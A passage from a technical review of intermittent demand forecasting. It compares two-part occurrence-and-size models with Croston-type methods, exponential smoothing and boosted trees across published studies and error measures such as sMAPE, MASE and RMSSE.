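Rounding the mean gives zero only when the mean is below half a unit, whatever the probability of demand, so the result depends on the unit of measurement. If the company in the second row recorded demand in thousands, the mean would be 0.4 and the rounded forecast would be 0. In the running example (the first row), rounding raises the forecast from 0.6 to 1, which improves its sMAPE far less than reporting the median of 0 would. The rules agree if every order is for one unit, because the mean then equals the probability of demand and all the rules switch from 0 to 1 at a probability of one half.

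The median does not depend on the unit, but zeros pull it down even when demand occurs in most periods. In the third row the median is 1, but a forecast of 2 has a lower expected sMAPE (101% compared with 113%). The cut-off rule avoids this because it uses the probability only to decide whether to forecast an order, then forecasts the order's size as if demand were certain.

Most classification software applies a cut-off of 0.5 to the probability of demand, which minimizes the number of misclassified periods. Minimizing absolute error requires the same cut-off, while minimizing the quantile loss at the 95% level requires one of 0.05. A company can therefore keep one set of probabilities and choose the cut-off to suit each measure or decision.

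### When the day of the week predicts demand

Suppose a product sells with probability 0.1 on each of six days of the week and 0.9 on the seventh. Each order is equally likely to be for 1, 2 or 3 units, and a model has learned these probabilities correctly. Rounding, the median and the cut-off rule all give the same forecasts: 0 on the six quiet days and 2 on the busy one.

Under convention (a), a forecast of zero on a quiet day has an expected score of 0.1 × 200% = 20%. A forecast of 2 on the busy day scores 200% if no order comes and 35.6% on average if one does, so its expected score is 0.1 × 200% + 0.9 × 35.6% = 52%. The weekly average is (6 × 20% + 52%) / 7 = 24.6%. The table compares this with other forecasts. For convention (c), which leaves out days when the forecast and demand are both zero, it uses the long-run average. Convention (d) gives those days the maximum error.

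| Forecast | sMAPE, (a) | sMAPE, (c) | sMAPE, (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 on six days, 2 on the seventh | 24.6% | 107.5% | 178.9% |
| Always 0 | 42.9% | 200% | 200% |
| Always 2 | 164.8% | 164.8% | 164.8% |
| The mean: 0.2 on six days, 1.8 on the seventh | 175.7% | 175.7% | 175.7% |

Under (a), the day-by-day forecast beats a constant zero by 18 points. The whole gain comes from the busy day, where the expected error falls from 180% to 52%. If the same number of orders were spread evenly over the week, every day would have a 21% chance of demand, and no model could beat a constant forecast of zero.

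Learning a real weekly pattern may not improve a model's score. If the chance of demand were 0.5 on the seventh day and 0.1 on the other days, it would always be below the cut-off of 0.549 for these order sizes. The best forecast would then be zero all week, and a model that had learned the pattern would score the same as one that had not.

Under (d), the day-by-day forecast loses to a constant forecast of 2 because it gets no credit for correct zeros, and each order on a quiet day adds an error of 200% instead of about 36%. Under (c), it wins because correct zeros drop out of the average. Forecasting zeros on some days and orders on others therefore improves the score only if demand is predictable enough to cross the cut-off and the scoring gives some credit for correct zeros.

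The forecast with the best score under (a) is still too low overall. It totals 2 units a week, while customers buy 3 on average.

### A classifier followed by a size model

*Reframing demand forecasting* (Rožanec and Mladenić, 2021) tested the cut-off rule on three years of daily shipments by a European car-industry manufacturer. The data contained 516 series, each for one material and one client. Fewer than 6% of days had demand. Orders were on average 57 days apart in 467 of the series and 86 days apart in the other 49, which had more variable order sizes.

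Their method has two steps:

1. A classifier estimates whether there will be demand on a given day, using inputs such as the day of the week, the time since the last order and the average interval between orders. It is a CatBoost model trained on all the series together, with a cut-off of 0.5.
2. If the classifier predicts demand, a second model forecasts the order size. The candidates ranged from the product's most frequent past order size to a machine-learning model.

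They measured the classifier by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. Because they applied the cut-off before calculating the AUC, it equals the average of the classifier's accuracy on days with demand and its accuracy on days without demand. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

They also calculated MASE in two ways, once over only the days with demand and once over days when demand either occurred or was forecast. The second version leaves out days when demand and forecast were both zero, as convention (c) does for sMAPE. SPEC, which penalizes stock and shortages, covers every day. The table shows results for forecasts 14 days ahead.

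| Method | AUC | MASE, days with demand | MASE, days with demand or a forecast of it | Median SPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croston | 0.50 | 1.60 | 96.27 | 183 million |
| TSB | 0.53 | 1.03 | 42.85 | 83 million |
| Willemain's Markov chain and bootstrap | 0.50 | 0.86 | 1.38 | 199 |
| Classifier, smoothed order size | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 1,343 |
| Classifier, most frequent order size | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 95 |
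| Classifier, machine-learned order size | 0.97 | 0.53 | 1.05 | 39,918 |

The simple size models did better than machine learning, so the gain came from predicting occurrence. Training the classifier on all 516 series helped most for the 49 whose sizes varied, where it raised the AUC to 0.91 from the 0.74 achieved by training on those 49 alone. Rožanec and Mladenić conclude that two groups of products could replace the usual four-cell table. Products that sell in almost every period need only a size model, and all others also need a classifier.

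An AUC of 0.97 still allows many false alarms when demand is rare. Suppose the classifier is right on 97% of days with an order and 97% of days without one. If 60 of 1,000 days have orders, it would correctly predict about 58 of them but also predict orders on about 28 days that had none, so a third of its positive forecasts would be wrong. This helps explain why the MASE doubles, from 0.46 to 0.92, when the average includes days on which only the forecast was positive.

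The comparison with older methods is less convincing. Any method that puts every day in the same class has an AUC of exactly 0.5, and Croston designed his method to estimate a rate, not to predict which days will have demand. The SPEC of 183 million for Croston's method is also hard to explain, because a constant forecast equal to average demand had one of the best SPEC scores for the pump seal, and Croston's forecasts should be close to average demand. The formula that Rožanec and Mladenić print for Croston's method multiplies each interval by the order size, which Croston did not do. If their software used the same formula, they did not test Croston's method.

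The classifier's results are surprisingly good, with an AUC of 0.9700 for forecasts both 14 and 56 days ahead. On 64 products with steady demand, the two-part method had a MASE of 0.0052, so its errors were about half a percent of the naive method's. The aggregation method, ADIDA, had a MASE of 1.664. Rožanec and Mladenić attribute the equal AUCs to slow changes in demand. The data record the day on which goods left the factory, so a fixed delivery schedule could also make those days predictable far ahead. The same result would appear if an input such as the number of days since the last order included information from after the forecast date.

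The study also doesn't compare its forecasts with ones that multiply the classifier's probability by the order size, which would show what the cut-off contributes. Its results support using the calendar and other products' histories to predict whether demand will occur, but they don't show that turning the probability into a yes or no improves the forecast.

### What a hard cut-off throws away

Svetunkov and Sroginis call the cut-off in a 2022 version of this method arbitrary. They argue that the occurrence of intermittent demand is fundamentally unpredictable, so a model that classifies demand as zero or non-zero may fit noise. They prefer to estimate the probability and the order size separately and keep both estimates.

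The risk of fitting noise is greatest when the true probability is near the cut-off. Suppose customers buy one unit with probability 0.45 every month, and a forecaster estimates that probability from the previous twelve months. About 26% of the time, seven or more of those months will have had demand by chance. With a cut-off of 0.5, the forecaster would predict demand in about a quarter of months and none in the rest, although the true probability is the same every month. If the forecaster reported the estimated probability instead, the forecast would change gradually, staying mostly between 0.25 and 0.65.

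The cut-off also removes differences that matter when deciding what to stock. A product with a 1% chance of demand and one with a 49% chance both get a forecast of zero, but a dealer who wants to serve most customers needs to stock only the second.

Whether demand is unpredictable depends on the data. A product that ships on a fixed schedule would not count as intermittent under Svetunkov and Sroginis's definition. If the car-industry shipments were as predictable as the AUC suggests, most of the probabilities must have been close to 0 or 1, and rounding them to a yes or no would lose little information. The objection is much stronger for products like the running example, where no information changes the probability from 0.3.

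Svetunkov and Sroginis also criticize MASE because it can favor models biased toward zero. This applies less to the two versions of MASE in the 2021 paper. Both leave out days when demand and forecast are both zero, so a method that always forecast zero would get no credit for its correct forecasts and would miss every order by its full size.

A company that wants to keep the probability has to check that the classifier estimates it correctly. Rožanec and Mladenić trained theirs with the focal loss, which gives more weight to cases that the model gets wrong. The loss for one day is

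−(1 − q)^γ × log q

where q is the probability the model gave to what actually happened and γ is a constant. With γ = 0, this is the ordinary loss for a classifier, and the best answer is the true probability. With γ = 2, a common setting, the best answer for a day with a true 10% chance of demand is about 31%. A true chance of 50% still gives 50%, so a cut-off of 0.5 works as before. But multiplying 31% by the average order size would make the forecast three times too high.

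### Did sMAPE lead forecasters to model zeros?

Hewamalage and colleagues suggested zero-inflated models for forecasting intermittent series when the forecasts will be scored with sMAPE. A large 2017 contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, gives some evidence of what forecasters do under that measure. Contestants predicted daily views of about 145,000 Wikipedia pages and were scored with sMAPE. Page views, like demand, are counts, and many pages have few readers.

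Bojer and Meldgaard (2021), in *Kaggle forecasting competitions*, reviewed the descriptions that contestants posted. They print the contest's sMAPE formula without a rule for days when views and forecast are both zero. They also list the methods behind 12 of the top 25 entries; the other 13 teams did not describe theirs. Nine of the 12 used neural networks, alone or with other methods, and the other three used statistical models or combinations. The list names no zero-inflated or hurdle model, but its categories are broad, so an entry labeled "neural network" could contain a separate part for zeros.

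Artur Suilin's winning entry could forecast exact zeros without such a model. According to *How it works*, the entry was a recurrent network that took as input the logarithm of past views, with one added to each count beforehand to allow zeros. It also used each page's median and its views a quarter, half a year and a year earlier. Suilin trained it with a smoothed version of sMAPE and averaged the predictions of 30 saved copies of the network to reduce random variation. Finally, Suilin rounded each prediction to the nearest whole number and replaced negative values with zero.

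Rounding works better for a network trained on smoothed sMAPE than for a forecast of the mean. In the running example, the mean of 0.6 rounds to 1, but the forecast with the lowest smoothed sMAPE is 0. The network should therefore learn to predict a value near zero, such as 0.01, which rounds to 0. Under convention (a), rounding lowers the expected sMAPE from 199% to 60%. Under (d), it raises the score slightly, to 200%. Rounding small predictions down to zero makes sense only if the scoring convention rewards correct zeros.

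sMAPE scores a single number, so a contestant only needs to know whether zero or a positive forecast would score better. The network could learn this directly from a suitable loss, so it never had to estimate the probability of a day without views. A two-part model would also estimate that probability, but the estimate itself isn't scored.

Medians did well for the same reason. *Web Traffic Time Series Forecasting* (Wan, Chen and Zhou, 2019), a student project, used the contest data up to July 2017 to forecast the following month.

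| Forecast for each page | sMAPE |
|---|---|
| Mean of the past two years | 69.5% |
| Median of the past two years | 52.8% |
| Median of the past two months | 39.7% |
| Recurrent neural network | 38.2% |

Replacing the mean with the median improved the score by 16.7 points, using only recent data improved it by another 13.1, and the neural network improved it by another 1.5. A median forecast is exactly zero for any page that had no views on more than half of the recent days, so it needs no separate model of zeros. But Wan and colleagues chose the median mainly because sudden spikes in traffic distort the mean, and their results don't show how much of the gain came from zeros.

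More elaborate models sometimes did worse than the median. On the 1% of pages with the most views, ARIMA scored 55.4% and the two-month median scored 38.8%. Facebook's forecasting program Prophet scored 97.4% on 1,000 randomly chosen pages. Wan and colleagues blame the low traffic and weak seasonal patterns of most pages.

Medians were also competitive in the contest. Almeida (2017), in *WTF*, used mostly median-based models and provisionally ranked 74th of 1,095 teams, scoring 39.7% against the leader's 34.8%. Almeida also tried to predict spikes from dates in each page's text, such as a celebrity's birthday. This helped slightly on the 9,500 pages with usable dates but barely changed the overall score.

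The eighth-placed entry used Kalman filters, a standard statistical method for tracking changing levels, on pages with clear patterns, and medians of moving medians on the others. Bojer and Meldgaard put its error about 6% above the winner's. *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions* (2020), an earlier version of their review, reports that the winner's error was 73% of the naive method's and the 50th-placed team's was 82%.

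In Nixtla's *Forecasting 145,000 Time Series in 7 Minutes with TimeGPT*, a newer model, the company's pretrained network, had an sMAPE 18.8% lower than a simple but strong statistical baseline from the contest on these data.

The Wikipedia contest is a weak test of which forecasts would score well on sMAPE for spare parts, because zeros were much less common. Bojer and Meldgaard found zeros in about 26% of the series, but the true share may be lower because they had first replaced missing values with zeros. The winner's final score was 35.5%, according to Wan and colleagues, so no more than 18% of the winner's daily forecasts can have had the maximum error of 200%, even if all the others were perfect. For the pump seal, a forecaster who never predicts zero gets the maximum error in two months out of three, so learning when to forecast zero could change the score far more than in the contest.

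## When do two-part models give better single-number forecasts than simple methods?

Simple methods did well on the Wikipedia data, and they are also hard to beat for products that rarely sell. These methods don't separately forecast whether demand occurs and how large it is. For the pump seal in January, the forecast is 0 from always predicting zero, 2 from repeating the last value, 0.67 from averaging either the whole history or just the last three months (a moving average), and 0.72 from simple exponential smoothing.

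### What separation can add

With plain averages, a two-part model gives exactly the historical mean, because the number of orders cancels out:

(orders / periods) × (total demand / orders) = total demand / periods

If the probability of demand and the distribution of order sizes never change, every past month is equally informative. The plain average then already estimates the mean, and splitting the history into how often orders occur and how large they are does not improve the forecast.

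Croston's method and its variants all estimate mean demand in each future period, according to *Another look at estimators for intermittent demand* (2016), so squared error is the natural way to judge them. The table gives the expected squared error of several forecasts in the running example, where nothing changes over time. Babai, Syntetos and Teunter give the formulas for the smoothing methods.

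| Forecast | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| The true mean, 0.6 | 1.040 |
| Average of 60 months | 1.057 |
| TSB, both constants 0.1 | 1.088 |
| Simple exponential smoothing, α = 0.1 | 1.095 |
| Average of 12 months | 1.127 |
| Always zero | 1.400 |
| Last value | 2.080 |

TSB does slightly better than exponential smoothing because it updates the order size only when an order arrives, so its size estimate draws on more months. Exponential smoothing with a constant of 0.088 would match TSB. Even knowing the true mean would cut exponential smoothing's squared error by only 5%, since the rest comes from the random timing and size of orders.

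Forecasting order probability and order size separately can help when only one of them changes. Suppose orders come in 30% of months, three quarters of them for one unit and the rest for nine, and the forecaster wants to notice quickly if orders become rarer. Exponential smoothing with α = 0.2 reacts quickly, but every order for nine units also raises the forecast by about 1.6. TSB can use a smoothing constant of 0.2 for the probability and 0.02 for the size. It then responds to a change in frequency just as fast, but its forecast has a variance of 0.22 instead of 0.61. The total squared error falls by 6%, from 6.10 to 5.71. If order sizes change instead, TSB with these settings adapts far more slowly than exponential smoothing, so the forecaster has to know which part is likely to change.

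Modeling occurrence and size separately can also help when they have different causes. Suppose a promotion raises the chance of an order from 0.1 to 0.4, and a larger pack raises the average order from 2 units to 10. Mean demand is 0.2 with neither, 0.8 with the promotion, 1.0 with the larger pack and 4.0 with both. A model that adds the two effects would predict 1.6 for the last case. A two-part model gets it right because it multiplies 0.4 by 10. Boosted trees can also learn the 4.0 directly, but only if the data include enough periods with both the promotion and the larger pack.

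Two-part models also have drawbacks, because the size component is fitted only to periods with demand and there are more settings to choose. On Royal Air Force (RAF) spare parts, Babai, Syntetos and Teunter found that choosing smoothing constants separately for each spare part raised the squared error by about 14% compared with using the same constants for all of them. This happened with both exponential smoothing and the corrected Croston method (SBA), so tuning on sparse data is a risk for simple methods too.

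### Croston's family against exponential smoothing

In the first large test of SBA, in 2005, Syntetos and Boylan found that it outperformed Croston's original method, simple exponential smoothing and a 13-month moving average. They compared the methods on 3,000 series from the car industry, using the mean signed error, a relative geometric root-mean-square error, and counts of how often each method beat the others.

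The signed error is closest to zero when the forecast total is correct. The geometric error is a root of the product of a method's errors, so it is lower when some forecasts are very close. In a month without demand, the error equals the forecast, so a lower forecast has a smaller error. In the running example, lowering the forecast from the true mean of 0.6 to 0.54 reduces the expected geometric error by about 5%. SBA's forecasts are always below Croston's, by 10% at a smoothing constant of 0.2, so the measure may account for part of SBA's lead. The effect should be weaker on the car parts, because most of them sold in most months.

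Babai, Syntetos and Teunter later measured the methods' squared error on 3,000 car parts with 24 months of data and on the 5,000 RAF parts with 84 months.

| Method | MSE, car parts | MSE, RAF | MASE, car parts | MASE, RAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 146.2 | 238.2 | 1.23 | **0.87** |
| Last value | 136.0 | 449.6 | 1.13 | 1.64 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 75.0 | 233.8 | 0.89 | 1.51 |
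| Croston | 75.1 | 232.9 | 0.89 | 1.49 |
| SBA | **74.9** | **231.0** | **0.88** | 1.41 |
| TSB | 75.0 | 232.2 | 0.89 | 1.40 |

Forecasting the mean minimizes expected squared error, so a preference for zero cannot explain the MSE columns. They show almost no benefit from separation, with SBA's MSE only 0.1% below that of exponential smoothing on the car parts and 1.2% below it on the RAF parts. Even these gaps overstate the advantage of the two-part methods, because the table reports each method with the constants that gave it the lowest MSE in the test, and the two-part methods had more settings to choose from. Exponential smoothing had six, SBA had 36 and TSB had 60. The zero forecast has the best MASE on the RAF parts, as expected when most months have no demand.

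In tests by Babai, Syntetos and Teunter, TSB did about as well as exponential smoothing on products in decline, where it should have an advantage. They picked out the parts whose average demand fell steadily, 469 from the car data and 190 from the RAF data. On the declining car parts, SBA had an MSE 11% below that of exponential smoothing, and TSB was only 1% below it. On the declining RAF parts, exponential smoothing did best, with TSB 1% behind and Croston's method 11% behind. They call TSB's modest results somewhat surprising, but exponential smoothing also lowers its forecast in every month without demand.

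### A warehouse where Croston's method failed

This property mattered much more at a Polish distribution center that sells mostly slow-moving items. *Accuracy of Intermittent Demand Forecasting Systems in the Enterprise* (Doszyń, 2020) used up to 205 weeks of sales to forecast the next five weeks for 13,783 products. The table shows results for smoothing constants of 0.1 and for a 19-week moving average, which has about the same memory. It gives bias as a share of each product's average past sales.

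| Method | Average bias | MASE | Compound error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croston | 70% too high | 1.55 | 2.91 |
| SBA | 62% too high | 1.50 | 2.76 |
| TSB | 4% too low | 0.90 | **1.47** |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 5% too low | 0.91 | 1.50 |
| Moving average | 13% too low | 0.88 | 1.53 |
| Always zero | 91% too low | **0.59** | 1.82 |

Croston's method and SBA did badly because they keep their last forecast when a product stops selling. The study did not test the historical mean, but the last row shows that sales in the test weeks averaged 91% of past sales. Forecasting the past average would therefore have been too high by about 9% of that average, a much smaller bias than that of Croston's method.

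MASE ranked the zero forecast first, so Doszyń proposed the compound error, which adds the absolute value of the bias to the mean absolute error. For a single product in a long test, no constant forecast scores better than the mean. Raising a forecast that is below the mean toward it reduces the absolute bias by the amount of the change and increases the mean absolute error by at most that amount, so the score never gets worse. The same is true of lowering a forecast that is above the mean. But the published figures use the average bias over all products, so forecasts that are too high for some products can cancel forecasts that are too low for others.

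A preference for zero therefore does not explain why TSB came first on the compound error. However, its lead over exponential smoothing is only 2%. Across all the settings tested, the best TSB result was 4% better than the best for exponential smoothing, but TSB had nine settings and exponential smoothing had three. Nearly all of the gap in the table is between methods that update in empty weeks and methods that don't.

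The ranking reversed for the 708 products that sold in about nine weeks out of ten. SBA did best, and TSB did worst apart from the zero forecast. Doszyń found this surprising, since SBA should forecast too low for products that sell often. SBA's downward correction may have helped because sales of these products in the five test weeks were about a fifth below their past average, and every method except the zero forecast came out too high. Five weeks are too few to show that the correction would help again.

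In another paper, Doszyń (2020), in *Biasedness of Forecasts Errors for Intermittent Demand Data*, recommended RMSSE instead, because squared errors reward unbiased forecasts.

### The M5 winners predicted the mean directly

The organizers of the M5 competition chose RMSSE for the same reason. They wanted forecasts of average sales, according to *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020; journal version 2022). The 5,507 teams forecast 28 days of sales for 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores. The final score, WRMSSE, covered totals as well as individual products.

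The table shows how much each method improved on Croston's method, for individual products in individual stores and on average over all levels.

| Method | One product in one store | All levels |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the value from a week earlier | 27.0% worse | 11.5% better |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 0.6% worse | 1.3% worse |
| Exponential smoothing, best version chosen automatically | 1.2% better | 29.9% better |
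| Winning entry | 4.5% better | 45.6% better |

Only the first column concerns intermittent demand, because totals rarely contain zeros. There, separating occurrence from size improved on simple exponential smoothing by 0.6%, and choosing a version that can follow weekly patterns gained twice as much. The large differences in the second column come from totals, where Croston's method misses seasonal patterns.

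The winning entry averaged six LightGBM models for each series, trained with the Tweedie loss. The third- and fourth-placed teams also used Tweedie losses, the fifth used a Poisson loss, and the second wrote its own asymmetric loss. The descriptions of the five winners mention no separate model of whether a sale occurs. Four of the teams predicted demand directly from past sales, prices and the calendar. The second-placed team predicted it directly from prices and the calendar alone, with a correction for trend. A forecaster can therefore use information about when customers buy without modelling the occurrence and size of demand separately.

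Even so, the winner's 4.5% gain on individual products was small, and ten of the other top 50 teams did better at that level. Adding information about promotions and special events to exponential smoothing made its forecasts of total sales 25.5% more accurate but its forecasts for individual products 0.2% less accurate.

Switch-Hurdle, a later two-part network from eMAG with a hurdle output, had a reported score of 0.631 on M5. The competition's winner, a set of boosted trees without separate parts, scored 0.520, which is considerably better if both scores used the same test days and weights.

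### Short tests can bring back the reward for zero

RMSSE favors forecasting the mean only if the test is long enough. Researchers take the square root for each product before averaging over products. With a single test period, the root undoes the square and leaves the absolute error. The table shows the expected root-mean-square error in the running example, before dividing by the product's past changes.

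| Length of test | Forecast 0 | Forecast 0.6 (the mean) |
|---|---|---|
| One month | **0.60** | 0.84 |
| Two months | **0.78** | 0.90 |
| Very long | 1.18 | **1.02** |

The product has no demand in 49% of two-month tests, and in those tests any positive forecast only adds error. This effect is small in M5 because it tests forecasts over 28 days and weights products by sales value. The effect could be large in three recent studies that used shorter tests or sparser products.

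Svetunkov and Sroginis report the largest gains from separation. They used weekly sales of about 31,000 products from three shops and held out the last two weeks. Before fitting any model, they tried to remove zeros caused by stockouts:

1. Measure the gaps between sales, and smooth them to estimate how the probability of a sale changes over time.
2. Work out how long a gap could plausibly last at that probability if nothing but chance were involved.
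3. Flag any gap longer than 99.9% of chance gaps as a stockout.

The method flags a possible stockout after five straight weeks without sales for a product that sells in eight weeks out of ten, but only after 20 for one that sells in three out of ten. It therefore works poorly for the slowest-selling products. In simulations with five-week stockouts, its AUC (guessing scores 0.5) was 0.98 for products that sold in 90% of periods, 0.75 at 30% and 0.47 at 10%. Svetunkov and Sroginis had no stock records from the retailer to check the flags against.

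The table gives the average RMSSE for three versions of each forecasting method. The first version ignored stockouts. The second used the stockout flags and a demand level estimated without the flagged weeks. The third did the same, but also forecast demand occurrence and size separately and multiplied them.

| Method | Ignoring stockouts | Using stockout flags | Flags and separate parts |
|---|---|---|---|
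| LightGBM | 0.954 | 0.925 | 0.665 |
| One linear regression for all products | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.842 |
| Smoothed history of each product | 0.963 | 0.955 | 0.838 |

Using the flags reduced the error by at most 3%. Separation reduced it by a further 28% for LightGBM and 12% for the other two methods, far more than in any of the comparisons above.

The last row is the most puzzling because it uses only each product's own smoothed history, and with plain averages the split would change nothing. Multiplying the smoothed probability by the smoothed size must have given noticeably different forecasts from smoothing demand directly. If those forecasts were usually lower, they would score better in a two-week test. This explanation fits the lower quarter of LightGBM's scores, which fell below 0.41 before separation and below 0.22 after it, as they would if forecasts had moved closer to zero for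 products that sold nothing in those two weeks. But the worst score rose from 60 to 125.

Svetunkov and Sroginis report neither the bias of their forecasts nor the score of a zero forecast, either of which would help settle the question. Most of their products were also less sparse than spare parts, which would weaken the effect. Scoring against recorded sales is another problem, because a correct forecast of what customers wanted would count as an error if the product was out of stock in the test weeks.

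### A hybrid that may count the zeros twice

In *Are Gradient Boosting Models Suitable for Intermittent Demand Forecasting?*, Kislinskii and Hameed (2026) tested boosted trees against older methods on the 5,000 RAF parts. They also built a hybrid in which the aggregation method IMAPA predicts the quantity and a CatBoost classifier predicts whether there will be demand. The rounded column in the table shows scores for the three-month forecasts after rounding to whole units.

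| Method | RMSSE, 3 months | RMSSE, 3 months, rounded | RMSSE, 12 months | MAE, 3 months | MAE, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing, chosen automatically | 0.482 | 0.413 | 0.617 | 2.57 | 2.46 |
| SBA | 0.512 | 0.434 | 0.626 | 2.77 | 2.67 |
| TSB | 0.456 | 0.409 | 0.624 | 2.38 | 2.28 |
| IMAPA | 0.462 | 0.399 | 0.604 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| CatBoost | 0.710 | 0.674 | 0.704 | 2.32 | 1.93 |
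| XGBoost, another boosted-tree library | 0.952 | 1.032 | 1.268 | 2.56 | 2.53 |
| IMAPA with CatBoost classifier | **0.417** | **0.376** | **0.596** | **1.80** | **1.85** |

Among the single methods, the two-part ones had no consistent advantage. TSB's RMSSE was 5% lower than that of exponential smoothing over three months and 1% higher over twelve, and SBA did worse than exponential smoothing in both tests. The boosted trees had the highest RMSSE, although one of them, CatBoost, had the lowest MAE of the single methods.

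The hybrid had the lowest error in every column, but it is an odd two-part model because IMAPA already forecasts average demand across all months, including those with none. Kislinskii and Hameed give no formula for combining the two outputs. If the hybrid multiplies them, or sets the forecast to zero when the classifier predicts no demand, it accounts for the zeros twice. In the running example, IMAPA would forecast about 0.6 units a month. Even with a perfect classifier, the hybrid would then forecast only 0.6 in the three months out of ten with demand, when customers order 2 units on average, so its total would be 70% too low.

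Several results suggest that lower forecasts explain much of the hybrid's success. Its gain over IMAPA was 19% to 25% on MAE, which favors forecasts of zero for these parts. On RMSSE, the gain was 10% over three months, 3% over six and 1% over twelve. Rounding IMAPA's forecasts, which turns anything below half a unit into zero, cut its three-month RMSSE by 14%, more than adding the classifier did. The study didn't test always forecasting zero. In *When Does Pooling Pay?*, which also used the RAF parts, SBA had an MAE of 2.65, about the same as its twelve-month MAE in this study. Always forecasting zero had an MAE of 1.17 there, so it would probably have had a lower MAE than the hybrid's 1.85 in this study.

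### When zero beats every model

*Comparing local and global forecasting models on highly intermittent time series* (Mścisz, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, did include the zero forecast. The data were weekly shipments of 1,200 products from the label manufacturer MCC Label, and 91% of the weekly values were zero. Each model forecast three successive 13-week periods. WRMSSE here weights products by units shipped, and the last column compares forecast and actual totals for each 13-week period.

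| Method | WRMSSE, weekly | MASE, weekly | WMAPE, 13-week totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | **0.247** | **0.14** | 100% |
| LightGBM, all products together | 0.259 | 0.28 | **77%** |
| TSB | 0.283 | 0.28 | 106% |
| ADIDA | 0.303 | 0.35 | 131% |
| Last value | 0.313 | 0.26 | 172% |
| LightGBM, one product at a time | 0.362 | 0.34 | 136% |
| Historical mean | 0.419 | 0.75 | 263% |
| Croston | 0.620 | 13.57 | 752% |

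On average, no model beat a forecast of zero at the weekly level, though LightGBM beat it on WRMSSE in the first of the three periods. Forecasting the median minimizes MASE, and the median is zero for nearly all of these products. Forecasting the mean should minimize WRMSSE, but in each test period at least 70% of products had no shipments, and any positive forecast for those products increases the error. The neural network DeepAR came second to the zero forecast on both weekly measures without learning anything useful. In the first period it forecast about 12.6 units a week for every product, when average demand was over 1,400.

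The 13-week totals are better evidence that LightGBM learned something. WMAPE still favors forecasting the median, and for most products the median total is also zero, yet LightGBM beat the zero forecast in all three periods. Mścisz explains that weekly measures penalize a forecast twice if it has the right amount in the wrong week, while totals ignore the timing. LightGBM's advantage came from learning across products, since the version trained on one product at a time did worse than the zero forecast. Like the M5 winner, LightGBM used a Tweedie loss and did not model separately whether demand would occur.

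TSB did far better than the historical mean, but this is weak evidence for separation. Total demand fell by more than half between the first test period and the last, which favors any method that gives more weight to recent weeks. The thesis does not include simple exponential smoothing, which would have shown how much of TSB's lead came only from weighting recent weeks more heavily. Croston's method failed for the same reason as at the Polish warehouse. Its forecasts stayed fixed for the 722 products with no shipments in any test period, at a median of 5,801 units a week.

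### Conditions under which separation helped

The fairest comparisons test two-part methods against exponential smoothing, using squared error over long test periods. In these comparisons, the two-part methods usually improved accuracy by about 1% or less. The exception was SBA, which improved accuracy by 11% on declining car parts but showed no similar gain on declining RAF parts.

Two-part models gained more over simple methods when they had information about whether demand would occur that the simple methods lacked, as the classifier for car-industry shipments did. When both kinds of model had the same information, as with the new car parts, modelling occurrence and size separately improved the MAE slightly but did not improve the RMSE.

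A company therefore has the best reason to try a two-part model if order frequency changes independently of order size, sizes vary widely, and it has enough orders, from one product or many, to estimate a typical size. To test whether modeling frequency and size separately helps, the company can give a one-part model the same inputs and amount of tuning, then compare the models' squared errors, averaged over all products before taking any root. Comparing each model's total forecast with total demand would show whether a lower error came from forecasting too little.

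## Do two-part models give better predictive distributions and stock levels?

Squared error measures the accuracy of a forecast of the mean, but a dealer who stocked only the mean would often run out. If a missing unit costs 19 times as much as an unsold one, the cheapest stock for a single month is the 95% quantile of that month's demand. If new stock takes three months to arrive, the dealer needs the 95% quantile of the three-month total. In the running example, that quantile is 5 units, while the mean total is 1.8.

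High quantiles use the two parts of a model differently from the mean. The quantile of demand at level τ is zero if the probability of no demand is at least τ. Otherwise it equals the quantile of order sizes at level

1 − (1 − τ) / p

For a part that sells in one month out of ten, the 90% quantile of demand is zero, the 95% quantile is the median order size, and the 99% quantile is the 90% quantile of order sizes. Six years of monthly records contain about seven orders for such a part, too few to show how large the top tenth of orders will be. The forecaster therefore has to assume a shape for the distribution, so two models that forecast the mean equally well can lead to very different stock levels.

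### iETS against plain historical quantiles

In January 2026, Damato and colleagues published the first comparison of local and global models for intermittent demand that scored whole distributions. They used 42,174 series from five datasets and kept every series with at least one zero. Their baseline was the static distribution, which takes its quantiles directly from past demand. The local models included iETS, which smooths demand occurrence and demand size separately.

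They divided each quantile loss by the historical quantiles' loss on the past data used to compute them. A score of 1 therefore means that a method did as well on new data as the historical quantiles did on the data they came from.

| Dataset | RMSSE, historical | RMSSE, iETS | 80% loss, historical | 80% loss, iETS | 99% loss, historical | 99% loss, iETS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 | 0.98 | **0.93** | 1.71 | **1.46** | **1.24** | 1.39 |
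| Online retailer | 1.35 | **1.34** | **3.09** | 3.10 | **7.06** | 7.18 |
| Auto | 0.82 | 0.82 | **1.31** | 1.32 | 4.16 | **3.10** |
| Carparts | 0.64 | **0.60** | 1.12 | **1.02** | **1.79** | 2.92 |
| RAF | **0.61** | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 | **2.12** | 2.61 |

On M5, iETS reduced the RMSSE by 5% and the loss at the 80% quantile by 15%. At the 99% quantile, iETS did worse than the historical quantiles on four of the five datasets, including by 23% on the RAF spare parts and 63% on Carparts.

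The exception, Auto, has only 18 months of history per product, so its historical quantiles can't go above the largest monthly demand in those 18 months. If the demand pattern doesn't change, the next month's demand has up to a 1 in 19 chance (about 5%) of exceeding that maximum, but it should exceed a 99% quantile only 1% of the time. A fitted distribution can extend beyond the maximum. The RAF parts have 72 months of history, which lowers the chance to at most 1.4%, so limiting the historical quantiles to the past maximum makes little difference.

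The software may explain part of iETS's weak results. In an earlier test on the same 5,000 RAF parts, Damato and colleagues used an older version of the package, and iETS had a 99% loss of 3.72, compared with 2.61 in the later test. The historical quantiles scored 2.12 both times.

### Whether a separate occurrence estimate helps

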